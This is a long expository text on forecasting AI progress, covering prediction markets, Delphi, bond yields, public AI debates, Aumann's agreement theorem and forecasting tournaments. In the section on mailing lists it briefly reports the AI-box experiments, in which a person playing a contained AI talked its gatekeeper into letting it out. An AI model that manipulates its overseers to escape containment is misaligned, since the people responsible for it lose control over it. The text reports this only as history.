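If the event happens, the buyer receives $50, a profit of about $21.90. This profit is b times the improvement in the logarithmic score from changing the forecast from 50% to 62%, or 100 ln(0.622/0.5). Because the score is strictly proper, a trader maximizes their expected profit from a single trade by moving the price to exactly the probability they believe.

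The sponsor pays each later trader for improving on the previous forecast, so the payments in between cancel out. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that the sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade. If a question's N possible answers start out equally likely, the sponsor can lose at most b ln N, which is $69.31 in the example.

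The subsidy has to be large to pay for much research. If a trader's research justifies moving the price from 50% to 90%, their expected profit is about $37 when b is 100. To offer an expected profit of $37,000, a sponsor would have to risk losing about $69,000 on that one question.

### Markets compared with discussion

In the 2000s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that markets could correct the failures of discussion. *Group Judgments* compared three ways to combine what people know: averaging their separate estimates, discussion and markets. Sunstein argued that the pressures that make people conform also make them keep what they know to themselves. A market gives them a reason to reveal it, since they can profit from it only by trading.

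*Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets (or Hayek's Challenge to Habermas)* (Sunstein, 2006) applied this to cascades, neglected private information and polarisation. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas put free and equal discussion at the centre of democracy.

The urn experiment shows how a market could prevent a cascade. When the third person draws blue after two reds, urn A is still more likely, so a choice between A and B hides the draw. With Hanson's market maker, that person would sell until the price of urn A fell from 80 to 67 cents, and everyone could work out that the ball was blue.

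This compares a well-designed market with a badly run discussion, though, and methods such as IDEA also collect private estimates. Graefe and Armstrong therefore tested markets against both structured methods and ordinary meetings, using 227 students in 44 groups, most with four to six members. Each group estimated ten percentages. For example, one question gave the share of Americans who were 65 or older in 1900 (4.1%) and asked for the share in 2000. Some groups met and talked. In "nominal groups", members made estimates alone, talked, and then made final estimates alone. Other groups used a two-round Delphi, and the rest traded with play money through an automated market maker.

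| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Questions with significantly better answers than meetings | Questions with significantly worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Meeting | 7.21 | – | – |

The overall differences were small enough to be due to chance. Only Delphi did significantly better than an average of the members' first estimates. Students found the market the hardest method to use and were least satisfied with it. Eight specialists, including Hanson, had predicted that Delphi would come first and markets second.

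The experiment did not give markets much chance to show their main strength, which is collecting facts that different people hold. All the students had roughly the same general knowledge, and there were no bosses in the room to intimidate them. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment in which markets did as well as Delphi on long-term forecasting problems. Neither result supports replacing a good Delphi with a market. (Forecasting tournaments in the 2010s later compared markets with scored polls on real events.)

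Graefe and Armstrong suggest that the markets did poorly because traders could not explain their trades. Someone who sees a price rise cannot tell whether the buyer has found new evidence or made a mistake. The reasons also matter to people who use the forecast. If the price of a contract on AGI by 2035 rises from 30 to 40 cents, a legislature might respond differently depending on whether traders expect cheaper chips or better training methods. An exchange can add a comment page, but traders who explain their reasons before they finish buying will have to pay more.

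### Long questions about AI

A bet on the distant future ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. At 4% a year, a guaranteed dollar in 20 years is worth 1/1.04²⁰, or 46 cents, today. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive by then should pay no more than 46 cents for a contract that pays a dollar at the end of the 20 years if it has, unless they expect to sell the contract early. Anyone who reads the price as a probability will therefore badly underestimate the trader's confidence.

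At 4% interest, if a bet lasts longer than about 18 years, at least one of the two buyers would do better to leave the money in the bank, however strongly they disagree. A "yes" and a "no" contract together pay $1, so the buyers have to put up $1 between them. Even if each is certain of winning, contracts that pay out in 20 years are worth only 91 cents in total to them today.

The obvious fix is to invest the stakes and pay traders the interest. The $1 then grows to $2.19 over the 20 years, and both sides can expect to gain even if they disagree only modestly. The US exchange Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024. Selling early, as Hanson proposed for Wegener's heirs, helps only if opinion changes soon enough.

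Paying interest can't fix a market on human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. In Chen and Pennock's formula, v is then zero, so the price is zero whatever the probability. A low price would therefore be almost no evidence of how likely traders think extinction is.

Two people can get around this if the one betting on survival pays in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. If Yudkowsky could earn 2% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $129, so the bet is worth taking only if he puts the chance of survival below 129/200, or about 65%. But Caplan has to trust Yudkowsky to pay, which makes it hard to turn such bets into a market among strangers.

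Long-term questions also attract few traders. Even the Iowa market nearly stopped when students left for the summer, and traders exchanged only three shares in the week of the Republican convention. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2013) reports that a later market on foreign events that Hanson helped to run had about 300 users a month for about 100 questions. A market maker lets a single trader set a price, but that price is only one person's opinion.

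The exchange also has to decide what counts as AGI. Suppose a trader is 90% sure that machines will be able to do most office work by 2040, but only 60% sure that the judge would call this AGI. A contract that pays $1 if the judge does so is worth 54 cents to them, before allowing for interest. A strict test would settle the dispute over wording, but might measure something less important.

One proposal would pay traders according to what later traders believe, instead of relying on a judge. A contract bought in 2026 might pay out in 2030 at whatever probability the market then assigns to AGI by 2050. This frees the money after four years and uses the better information that people should have by then. But traders may forecast one another's opinions instead of AI. If everyone expects the price to stay at 40%, traders who think it is wrong can't expect to profit by correcting it.

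Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen tried to solve this problem in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023). Their market closes at a random time and scores people's forecasts against the forecast of a later participant who has seen more information. Under their assumptions, honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. But the later participant may not know anything useful about 2050.

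Conditional contracts address a different problem, which is that a market price comes without reasons. A contract on AGI by 2040 might return everyone's money unless a model passes a certain benchmark by 2028. If its price is much higher than that of the ordinary contract, traders think the benchmark matters. Hanson's logarithmic rule suits such bets because it leaves the market's probability for the condition itself unchanged. However, the prices can mislead people who use them to choose policies. Traders might think a catastrophe is more likely if a safety law passes, but only because legislators tend to pass such laws when the danger is already high.

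### What interest rates imply

Someone who expects the world to end could also just take out a long loan and spend the money. If many people did this, interest rates would rise. In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this idea to infer what investors expect of AI, in an essay called *AGI and the EMH*. (EMH stands for the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect the available information.)

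They argued that interest rates should rise whether people expect AI to go well or badly. If it will make them much richer, they have less reason to save now. If it will kill them, they have no reason to save for later. A standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, combines the two:

r = ρ + θg + δ.

Here ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth in consumption, θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If investors instead expect growth of 30%, the rate is 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction adds five percentage points. In early 2023, inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds yielded only about 1.5%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors were not expecting transformative AI of either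 kind within 30 years.

The bond market has several advantages over a contract on AGI. It is enormous, it needs no definition of AGI, and a trader can profit before AGI arrives. If the yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, its price falls by about a quarter, so anyone who has bet against it gains immediately. But the trader profits early only if other investors change their minds in time. A trader who expects them to notice only when AGI is about to arrive has little reason to take the risk.

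Critics also doubt that rates would have to rise. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, as may people who expect owning capital to matter far more afterwards, and this extra saving would push rates down. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), found that long-term US yields typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. In their model, this could mean that investors came to expect slower growth, or to think extinction or extreme abundance less likely.

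The size of the effect depends heavily on timing. Suppose that in 2023 investors saw a 40% chance that AI would raise the interest rate to 31% in 2050, and otherwise expected 1.5% throughout. A bond that pays in 2053 would be exposed to the higher rate for only three years, so its yield would be about 2.4%. Government borrowing or an ageing population could easily hide a difference of about one percentage point. The low rates of 2023 are therefore good evidence that bond investors did not expect explosive growth within a few years, but much weaker evidence about what they expected around 2050.

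### AI markets in 2026

By 2026 people could bet on AI developments with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, or with play money on Manifold. Some traders are AI programs. Real-money questions typically resolve within weeks or months. Examples include which company's model will lead a public ranking at the end of the month and whether a company will release a model by a given date.

These contracts tie up little money and have fairly clear answers. They can also draw on the kind of local knowledge that interested Hayek, since employees often know when their company plans to release a model. An employee who trades on that knowledge makes the price more accurate, but outsiders who keep losing to employees may stop trading.

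The exchanges have had more trouble with AGI itself. Some contracts depend on whether OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI by a certain date. This is easy to check, but a company can have commercial reasons to make the announcement early, late or never. The good calibration record published in 2026 does not show how far to trust markets with distant deadlines, because it covers only questions that had already resolved, and a contract on AGI by 2030 or 2050 can resolve before its deadline only if the answer is yes.

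## Open debate about advanced AI, 1973–2023

Most arguments about advanced AI took place on a stage or in essays answering one another online, and people stopped when they liked. Nobody chose a balanced panel, set everyone the same question or combined the answers into one number. These debates supplied many of the ideas that later surveys and tournaments asked about, but they rarely established who was right.

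### The Lighthill debate

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund AI research and doubted that the work was producing results. It asked James Lighthill, a mathematician who studied fluid flow, for an outsider's view. The council may not have wanted an entirely independent view. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) cites research by the historian Jon Agar showing that Lighthill was given strong guidance about what he was expected to find.

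Lighthill (1972) spent two months reading and talking to researchers for *Artificial Intelligence*. He reported respectable progress in automating specific tasks and in building computer models of the brain, but thought that attempts to build robots with general abilities had largely failed. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its contents grows far faster, a problem researchers called the combinatorial explosion. Programs coped with this problem only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject.

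Lighthill also forecast that AI would break up as a field over the next 25 years, with each part joining the industry or science that used it. He thought a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever". Other scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill refused to speculate beyond 2000. He admitted that his forecast gave little detail, but thought nobody could properly offer more over 25 years.

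In 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London, where Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. His opponents were Donald Michie, who had led AI research at Edinburgh, the psychologist Richard Gregory, and John McCarthy of Stanford, who had named the field. McCarthy's notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), suggest that he and Lighthill disagreed less about what programs could do than about what AI was for. Lighthill judged the work by its value to industry or brain science, while McCarthy thought AI studied the mechanisms of intelligence for their own sake. McCarthy also thought 25 years was too soon to call AI a failure, but he conceded that too many researchers were satisfied to make a computer do something new without learning anything general from it.

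Lighthill was right that nobody would build a general-purpose intelligence by 2000, but he was too pessimistic about some narrower tasks. He wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. Chess is harder to judge, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but relied on fast search and human chess knowledge, as the programs Lighthill described had done.

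Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up after the report, and *Lighthill 1973 Report* describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. This makes the forecast harder to judge, at least for Britain, because funders who expect a line of research to fail can contribute to its failure by withdrawing money.

### A panel of AI researchers

AI researchers were also discussing what would happen if they succeeded. In 1972 ten of them, including McCarthy, Michie and Gregory, met at Lake Como in Italy to consider the social effects of their work. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) found that the attendees predicted risks but put off doing anything about them.

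The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, convened a 25-person panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008. The members talked by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel was also sceptical that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. The subgroup that studied these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely.

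The interim report contains no probabilities. "Low likelihood" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million, so nobody can score the forecast. It is also unclear how many members disagreed. The panel consisted of AI researchers, while the warnings came from outside the field and seemed alarmist to those inside it, as Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*. Five years after the panel, Selman described a change of mood among many AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machines finally learning to see and hear.

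The panel did better on nearer dangers. It recommended research on malicious software that could learn about its victims, although the co-chairs knew of no such attacks at the time. Some members also asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion", which would have been a useful first step towards forecasting one.

### Mailing lists and blogs

Many of the outsiders had met online. In the 1990s Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued about superhuman AI on a mailing list for the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about future technology. Yudkowsky started another list, SL4, in the early 2000s. Members could develop ideas that few academic journals would have considered, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought some of those ideas to a much wider audience.

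One dispute was whether people could contain a dangerous AI by letting it communicate only through text. In 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI in two private conversations and both times persuaded the other person to let it out. The participants kept the conversations secret, so others knew that some argument had worked but could not examine it.

The best-known exchange was between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson had started two years earlier. Thousands of people followed the debate, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected AI to transform the economy gradually, as farming and industry had, through many inventions by many people. Yudkowsky thought that one AI might learn to improve its own design, use each improvement to make the next, and quickly overtake everyone else.

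The exchange showed that the two forecasts rested on different assumptions about progress. Hanson thought it came mostly from many small improvements, which spread between firms, while Yudkowsky gave more weight to a few deep insights that one team could exploit alone. They did not agree on a list of events that would show who was right, and each side can cite later developments in its support. Several rival companies have built similar models, which fits Hanson's view better. But those models learn by general methods and do not depend on the large hand-built stores of knowledge whose promise Hanson defended in 2008.

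### Aumann's agreement theorem

Hanson had already co-written a paper arguing that honest people should not go on disagreeing in this way. It starts from a theorem in Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*. Two people have different private information and estimate the probability of the same event. Both reason perfectly by the rules of probability, which makes them ideal "Bayesians". The theorem has two further premises:

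- **A common prior.** Before learning anything private, both would have given the same probability to every possible state of the world.
- **Common knowledge of the estimates.** Each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

It follows that their estimates are equal, even if they rest on quite different evidence.

To prove this, we call the two people Ana and Ben, and let P be the smallest set of possibilities that they commonly know to contain the truth. We can divide P into pieces, one for each thing that Ana might have learned. If it is common knowledge that Ana's estimate is 40%, then it must be 40% in every piece, so the event has a probability of 40% across P. We can also divide P by what Ben might have learned, and the same reasoning shows that his estimate is also the event's probability across P, so the two estimates are equal.

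Aumann points out that merely knowing each other's estimates is not enough. His example works well with cards. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and asks for the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. Ana learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is a 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. Suppose the card is a 1:

1. Ana knows that it is a 1 or a 2, and says "50%". Ben learns nothing from this, because Ana would say the same if the card were high.
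2. Ben knows that it is a 1, 2 or 3, and says "33%". Ana can infer that it is not a 4, but knew that already.
3. Ana says "50%" again. This time Ben learns something. If the card were a 3, Ana would have known that it was high and now also that it was not a 4, and would have said "0%". It must therefore be a 1 or a 2.
4. Ben says "50%", and they agree.

Neither has mentioned a fact about the card, and Ana could easily seem stubborn in step 3. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if each person could have learned only a finite number of things. It also showed that two people can repeat the same conflicting numbers for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree.

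People who exchange estimates until they agree may settle on a different number than they would by sharing their evidence. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, Ana sees one and Ben sees the other, and each estimates the chance that the coins match. Both will keep saying "50%", although together they know the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, someone who sees heads says "51%" and someone who sees tails says "49%", so their first estimates reveal how both coins landed.

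Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, found in *The Complexity of Agreement* that reaching agreement need not take too many messages. He had suspected that people disagree because it would take too long. Two people can come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ after about 1/(δε²) messages, up to a constant factor, however much each of them knows. To come within ten percentage points nine times out of ten, they would need on the order of 1,000 messages. Deciding what each message should say is harder, and Aaronson admits that his method for people with limited computing power is still impractical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes faster methods that do not require a common prior. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) leaves open the question of when the agreed estimate is close to correct.

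### Why people still disagree

Aaronson imagines that Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, while Alice puts it at 90%. If they met the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect her reply to raise Bob's estimate to 90% on average. If she expected him to end up lower after combining her view with his own evidence, she should already have lowered her estimate. People who argue about AI do not expect to move each other this way, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must not hold for them.

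Common knowledge is the easiest premise to satisfy, since people who trust each other can say their estimates aloud. But a single estimate does not show how much evidence it is based on. In Aumann's example, someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias will give heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss after seeing either one head in one toss or three heads in four. Ideal Bayesians could resolve this by continuing to exchange estimates, but most people who debate AI exchange at most one.

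The assumption that people reason perfectly is also false. Aumann notes that people can respect each other's ability and still suspect each other of systematic bias. In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) considered people who share a prior but cannot do all the calculations. If they accept certain simple consistency rules, they can knowingly disagree about the world only if they also disagree about the size of someone's average error. New facts about computer chips would not by themselves resolve a disagreement about average error.

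In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest. They argue that people keep disagreeing partly because each assumes that they reason better than others, though they disapprove when somebody else assumes the same.

Aaronson rejects the common prior instead. He argues that Sunday school teachers help form five-year-olds' starting views about religion, rather than updating a view the children share with every other child. Hanson (2006) responds to this kind of argument in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, claiming that people who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. On his view, Ana has no reason to favour her own prior over Ben's if she thinks they got them by equally arbitrary accidents. Aaronson, who knew the argument from an earlier version, answers that Ana can work out what she would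 believe with Ben's prior without being obliged to believe it.

"Dishonest" seems too strong a word for most disputes about AI, because people who overrate their own judgement are mistaken but not lying. The assumption of a common prior is also least plausible where there is little evidence. Whether people compare AI with electricity or with the rise of humans depends partly on how they weigh analogies, and they may still disagree however much data they share. This is also a problem for Delphi. Aumann points out that reconciling people's estimates makes sense if they have different information, but not if they have different priors. Still, Cowen and Hanson identify a useful test. Someone who rejects an equally informed colleague's forecast should be able to explain why the colleague is more likely to be wrong.

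### Borrowed dates and self-selection

People also agree for worse reasons than the ones Aumann described. Many adopt an AGI date from someone they respect without knowing much about the evidence behind it. In October 2022 Sam Clarke and a colleague asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk, whose views on AI timelines they relied on most. The 91 who replied most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Anyone could take part, so the survey shows whom these users relied on but not how common deference is across the field.

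In 2020 Cotra published a detailed model with a median date of about 2050 for AI that would transform the economy. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040. People who had adopted the first date had good reason to move theirs by ten years too, but an observer who saw them all move might think that many people had independently found new evidence.

This kind of double counting can change a group's forecast. Suppose ten people publish dates for AGI. One worked out 2040, five others adopted that date, and the remaining four each arrived at 2060 on their own. The median of all ten dates is 2040, but the median for the five people who worked out their own dates is 2060.

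Adopting someone else's forecast date is often sensible, but the borrowed date isn't separate evidence. To avoid cascades, forecasters could also give the date they would have chosen without other people's forecasts, and an organiser could combine those dates instead. Those with no view of their own could leave that answer blank.

Open debate also attracts people with strong opinions, and few people write books predicting slow progress. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* reports a rough comparison in which public predictions put human-level AI up to 23 years earlier than survey answers from similar groups did. Researchers who worked specifically on AGI also expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, perhaps by a few decades. They may have understood the subject better, or chosen to work on it because they were already optimistic.

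### The olympiad bet

In late 2021 Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, on much the same question he had argued with Hanson. Christiano expected the economy to grow much faster for years before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change. This time they looked for events to which they would give different odds.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it surprisingly hard to identify a clear disagreement that would resolve soon. Yudkowsky named several events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. But Christiano noted that Yudkowsky would struggle to win such a bet before 2045 unless the world ended. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the one suitable disagreement they found. Christiano gave an AI a less than 8% chance of winning gold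 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave it a more than 16% chance.

Christiano had to name a number, so he looked up past problems and medal thresholds, and then raised his estimate from less than 4%. He also said in advance what would change his mind and by how much, which readers of most debates never learn. A gold medal would raise his estimated chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%.

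Yudkowsky stood to gain more credibility than Christiano. If we treat their forecasts as exactly 16% and 8%, respectively, an AI winning a gold medal would double the weight of Yudkowsky's judgement relative to Christiano's (16/8). If no AI won gold, Christiano's relative weight would rise by a factor of only 1.1 (92/84), because both had expected that result. Christiano first suggested that readers adjust their trust by these amounts, but later decided that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question carefully enough to justify it.

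Even this bet needed clarifying, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes Christiano as saying that he meant an AI built before that summer's contest. Yudkowsky won in July 2025. But the result was weak evidence about how suddenly AI would transform the economy because, as Christiano had warned, the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

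### Paying for arguments

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published several of its own estimates, including a 20% chance of AGI by 2043. It offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that changed one of those estimates enough. The contest ended when FTX collapsed two months later.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote about the probability of AGI by 2043, or the probability that loss of control would lead to an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. A panel of staff judged the essays by how much they informed its thinking. This gave critics a reason to address the assumptions behind the funder's spending, but it rewarded them for being persuasive, and nobody could check whether they were right by the time the prizes were awarded. *AGI and the EMH*, the essay on interest rates,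 won one of the two top prizes. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly become far more capable and escape its training.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did not win, but the structure of their entry made its forecast easier to criticise. They listed ten conditions for transformative AGI by 2043, estimated the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiplied the results to get 0.4%. For example, they gave a 16% chance that the AI would be cheap enough to run. A reader who thinks 80% is more realistic can change that number alone and get 2%.

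## Forecasting tournaments, 2011–2020

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, unlike essay contests, which reward people for persuading the judges. Organizers can reward accuracy only if many people answer the same questions and the outcomes are known soon enough to score. Before the best-known tournament began, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had spent nearly twenty years scoring political experts' forecasts, with discouraging results.

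### Tetlock's study of experts

Tetlock asked economists, political scientists, journalists and others about events such as elections and wars. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10. The Long Now Foundation (2007) reports 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports more than 82,000 forecasts, probably because it counts all three ratings for each question.

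The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Non-experts did even worse, as Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, although many people took the result to mean that expertise is useless for forecasting. Simple statistical rules did better than the experts. Someone predicting an election should therefore look at the past record before asking an expert, but has no reason to prefer a random member of the public to the expert.

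How the experts thought mattered more than their credentials. Tetlock called those who explained most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them "foxes". The blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%. Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them, perhaps because they knew enough to explain away whatever did not fit their theory.

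### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a four-year forecasting tournament. Five university-based groups recruited forecasters and competed to give the most accurate probabilities for the same events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project, which had the best forecasts in each of the first two years.

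The project was also an experiment. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how more than 2,000 volunteers were randomly assigned to four groups in the first year. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, some joined online teams, and the rest traded in a prediction market. Those outside the market also received either no training or about 45 minutes of training in imagining scenarios or in probability. Without random assignment, keen forecasters might have chosen the teams or the training and made both look more effective than they were.

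The probability course taught people to start with a reference class, a set of similar past events, and check how often the outcome had occurred. For one question, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea in the last four months of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the usual rate for such a period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did worse on this question than untrained people working alone. Because a sound method can do badly on a single question, the researchers needed many questions, and 199 closed in the first two years.

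The table shows average Brier scores for the second year, using Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, where a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained in probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained in probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
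| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training alone reduced error by about 8% compared with untrained people working alone, teamwork alone by 18%, and the two together by 28%. The first year's figures were similar. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so these averages could be misleading, but training and teamwork still helped when Mellers and colleagues compared people on the same questions.

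In the first year, people who saw the spread of others' forecasts did better than people who saw no forecasts but their own, and team members did better still. This suggests that exchanging reasons helps beyond the numerical feedback of a Delphi. But these scores measure individual accuracy, and better individual forecasts do not guarantee a better combined forecast. Dalkey's students at RAND had also improved individually, by far more than their group answer did.

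### Superforecasters

After the first year, the project put its 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, into five teams of their own and called them superforecasters. Their scores did not fall back towards the average, as would be expected if they had merely been lucky. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports this result two years in a row.

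Individual traits partly explain superforecasters' accuracy. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, and finds that the more accurate forecasters tended to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question as they updated on news, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6.

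Good teammates also made forecasters more accurate. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) compared people who had narrowly qualified for a top team with people who had narrowly missed. The two groups had been almost equally accurate in the first year. In the second, an invitation to a top team improved accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Everyone near the cutoff was already very good, so the comparison doesn't show how much a top team would help an average forecaster.

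A study cited in *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) found that superforecasters were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. But the analysts' forecasts were combined through an internal prediction market, while the superforecasters' project used its own statistical formula, so some of the gap may come from this difference in method.

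### How the teams talked

Team members communicated online, usually under usernames, and had no appointed leader. They shared news articles and criticised one another's reasoning, but each person submitted a separate forecast, so the team did not have to agree. They could also see how accurate each teammate had been on past questions.

Horowitz and colleagues analysed the comments from the second and third years. Members of top teams wrote longer explanations and were more likely to continue the discussion after their first comment. They also contributed more evenly. In ordinary teams, on about half the questions, the busiest member posted at least eight times as many comments as the average member, which in a team of twelve is at least two-thirds of all comments. The busiest member of a top team typically posted three to six times the average.

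Teams in which more members commented were more accurate, even after allowing for training and top-team status, although the benefit levelled off once about 40% of members took part. Within top teams, the most accurate forecasts tended to come with explanations that both built on teammates' work and added new analysis, though the evidence for this is thin. None of these comparisons was randomised, so the results may only reflect that good forecasters have more to say.

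In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) studied when discussion improves estimates, using 969 face-to-face laboratory conversations about quantities such as distances and dates. Participants nearly always expected the discussion to improve their answers, but it often did not. It was more likely to help when the more knowledgeable members were also more confident, because groups tend to follow whoever sounds most confident.

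Members of the tournament teams could look up each other's scores, which gave them some protection against a confident but ignorant teammate. A panel discussing human-level AI can look up scores on short-term questions at best, and may have to judge its members by how sure they sound.

### Pushing the average outward

Suppose every member of a team gives an event a 70% chance. The obvious combined forecast is 70%, but the project found that it could do better by moving the average away from 50%. It used the formula

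p′ = pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where p is the average forecast and a controls the size of the adjustment. If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is 2.5, an average of 70% becomes

0.7^2.5/(0.7^2.5 + 0.3^2.5) = 0.410/(0.410 + 0.049) = 0.89,

or 89%. An average of 30% becomes 11%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why this adjustment works. One reason is that random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean towards the middle. If the best possible forecast is 95%, a forecast can be at most five points too high, but it can be fifty points too low. Using the median largely avoids this problem, so Baron and colleagues were puzzled to find that medians also needed adjusting.

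Their explanation was that sensible forecasters avoid extreme probabilities because they know they are missing information. When different people are missing different things, the group knows more than any one member, so its forecast should be more confident than the members' own forecasts. The formula raises the odds to the power a. In the polarisation example, where three people each moved from even odds to 70%, the right value of a is therefore 3 if their evidence was independent and 1 if it all came from the same paper.

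We can also work out the cases in between. Call the logarithm of each person's odds L, and suppose that a fraction k of it comes from evidence everyone has seen. The group should count that shared part once and each of the n private parts separately, which gives

kL + n(1 − k)L.

The right value of a is therefore k + n(1 − k). If half of each person's evidence is shared, the three people should use a = 2, which turns 70% into 84%.

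The project's data broadly fit this account. The best value of a for the mean forecast was 2.43 among people who rated themselves more expert on a question and 3.08 among the others, who presumably knew they were missing more information. The adjustment reduced the less expert group's Brier score from 0.196 to 0.139, but Baron and colleagues chose a using the same questions on which they measured the gain, so these figures overstate the improvement. For the tournament's last season, the project chose its values from earlier seasons and settled on 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. Smaller values make sense for teams whose members have already shared their evidence, though the project also gave extra weight to recent forecasts and accurate people, which may have left less to correct.

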